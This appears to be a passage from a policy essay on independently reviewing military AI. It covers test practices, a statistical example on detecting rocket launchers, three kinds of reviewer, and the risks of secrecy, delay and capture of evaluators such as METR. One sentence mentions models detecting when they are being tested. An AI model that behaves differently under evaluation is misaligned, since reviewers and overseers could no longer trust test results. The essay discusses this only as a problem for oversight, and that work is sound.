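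Rivals can agree more easily on methods. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) lists 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts endorsed after almost two years of unofficial talks. The experts wanted testers to work under conditions close to those of real operations, test people and machines together, and plan for catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems. They also wanted governments to publish parts of their testing procedures. The experts did not speak for their governments and tested no systems, but a government could adopt these practices without revealing any weakness.

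The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot review military systems, because the General Assembly limited its work to non-military AI when it created the 40-member panel in August 2025. The panel's job is to summarize existing research. It could still report on problems that civilian and military models share, such as models' ability to detect when they are being tested.

### One claim, reviewed three ways

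Suppose a company says its new model matches human analysts at finding rocket launchers in satellite images. A reviewer would first have to set limits on how many launchers the model can miss and how many civilian trucks it can mistake for launchers.

The number of launchers in the test also matters. If the model and the analysts each search for n different launchers, and each finds a share p of them, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between their scores is about

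1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.84, the analysts' score in the Army's 2024 tests, the margins are:

| Launchers in each test | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percentage points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |
| 2,500 | 2 points |

If the two tie on 100 launchers, the model could still be ten points worse. Testing both on the same images usually narrows this margin, because neither gets an easier set. Under the rule from the software trials, ruling out a false-alarm rate of one truck in 1,000 requires testing about 3,000 trucks without a mistake.

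The test images should come from places and seasons not in the training data, and a separate team should add decoys. Analysts should then work with and without the model at wartime speed, which could be very fast. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The system's human reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision, though the Israeli military disputes parts of the report.

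Testers should also count the correct detections that analysts reject, because a good model can add little if its users ignore it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that test pilots in a Pentagon air combat programme often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

A congressional office, a professional society and an embedded evaluator would each handle this review differently.

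| Step | Congressional office | Professional society | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | A committee of Congress requests the study | The society approves it and foundations pay | A contract with the company sets the scope |
| Test | A research centre runs it on secret images | The panel builds a public test from commercial images | The evaluator tests the exact model and checks its training data |
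| Clear | The Pentagon removes secrets | The Pentagon reviews the text if the panel had secret briefings | The company removes trade secrets, and the Pentagon may remove more |
| Publish | A public report and a secret one for Congress | The full method, images and code | A short report that explains any redactions |
| Likeliest failure | The result comes too late | The Pentagon says the panel tested something else | Nobody tests the analysts |

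The congressional office is best placed to set the requirement. Its advisory panel could include the company, military analysts and experts on the laws of war, and could publish the acceptable error rates before the test so that nobody could adjust them afterwards. But if the review took as long as OTA's SDI study, developers who release improvements every 90 days, as those working with the 18th Airborne Corps did, would produce about ten new versions before the public saw a result.

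The society would produce the most open review. Other researchers could rerun its test on later models, as they can with the ship detector that the Berkeley researchers rebuilt. But the society would probably lack the military's own images and might not get the military's version of the model. The Pentagon could then dismiss the result, as the head of Golden Dome dismissed CBO's cost estimate.

The embedded evaluator would be the quickest, taking six weeks to four months on OpenAI's current terms. It could also catch test images that were already in the training data, which the others might miss. It would not see analysts at work unless the Pentagon joined the agreement. If the company had built the model only for the military, a rule like Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal models might keep even a favorable finding secret.

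A congressional office, a scientific society and an embedded evaluator could share the work of a review. The congressional office would set the acceptable error rates and obtain the data, and the society would critique the method before the test. The embedded evaluator would then confirm that the tested model was the one in use. This would take more coordination than a review by one institution, and the Pentagon could still stop the review by withholding the test images. Congress could reduce that risk by making access a condition of the programme's funding.

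### Secrecy, delay and capture

Military officials can reasonably object that a detailed report would help an enemy. An enemy who learned that the model misses launchers under snow could wait for snow. Reviewers can publish overall error rates and the comparison with analysts, and tell only Congress and the military the conditions in which the model fails. Outsiders would then have to trust that the secret part supports the public one. A reviewer who has a security clearance but works outside the programme can make it easier to trust the report, as Pake's committee did when it compared the two versions of the APS report.

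Supporters of rapid adoption worry more about delay, but a review need not hold up every use of a model. The military could let a new model sort images while testers check whether it is good enough to suggest targets. Reviewers can also work to a regular schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed several companies together, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. With regular reviews, developers may learn to do well on test images that reviewers reuse, so reviewers would need a steady supply of new ones.

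Capture is harder to prevent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

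Two facts partly answer this criticism. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the warning threshold. But neither fact helps if Anthropic ends the arrangement. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, although a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The company has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

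Government reviewers face similar pressure from the Pentagon and Congress. Hegseth halved the Pentagon's testing office in a week, and Congress closed OTA. A law could protect reviewers' access and fund them for several years at a time, though a later Congress could repeal it. Using several reviewers with different funders would also help, since the Pentagon cannot cut METR's budget and an AI company cannot cut GAO's.
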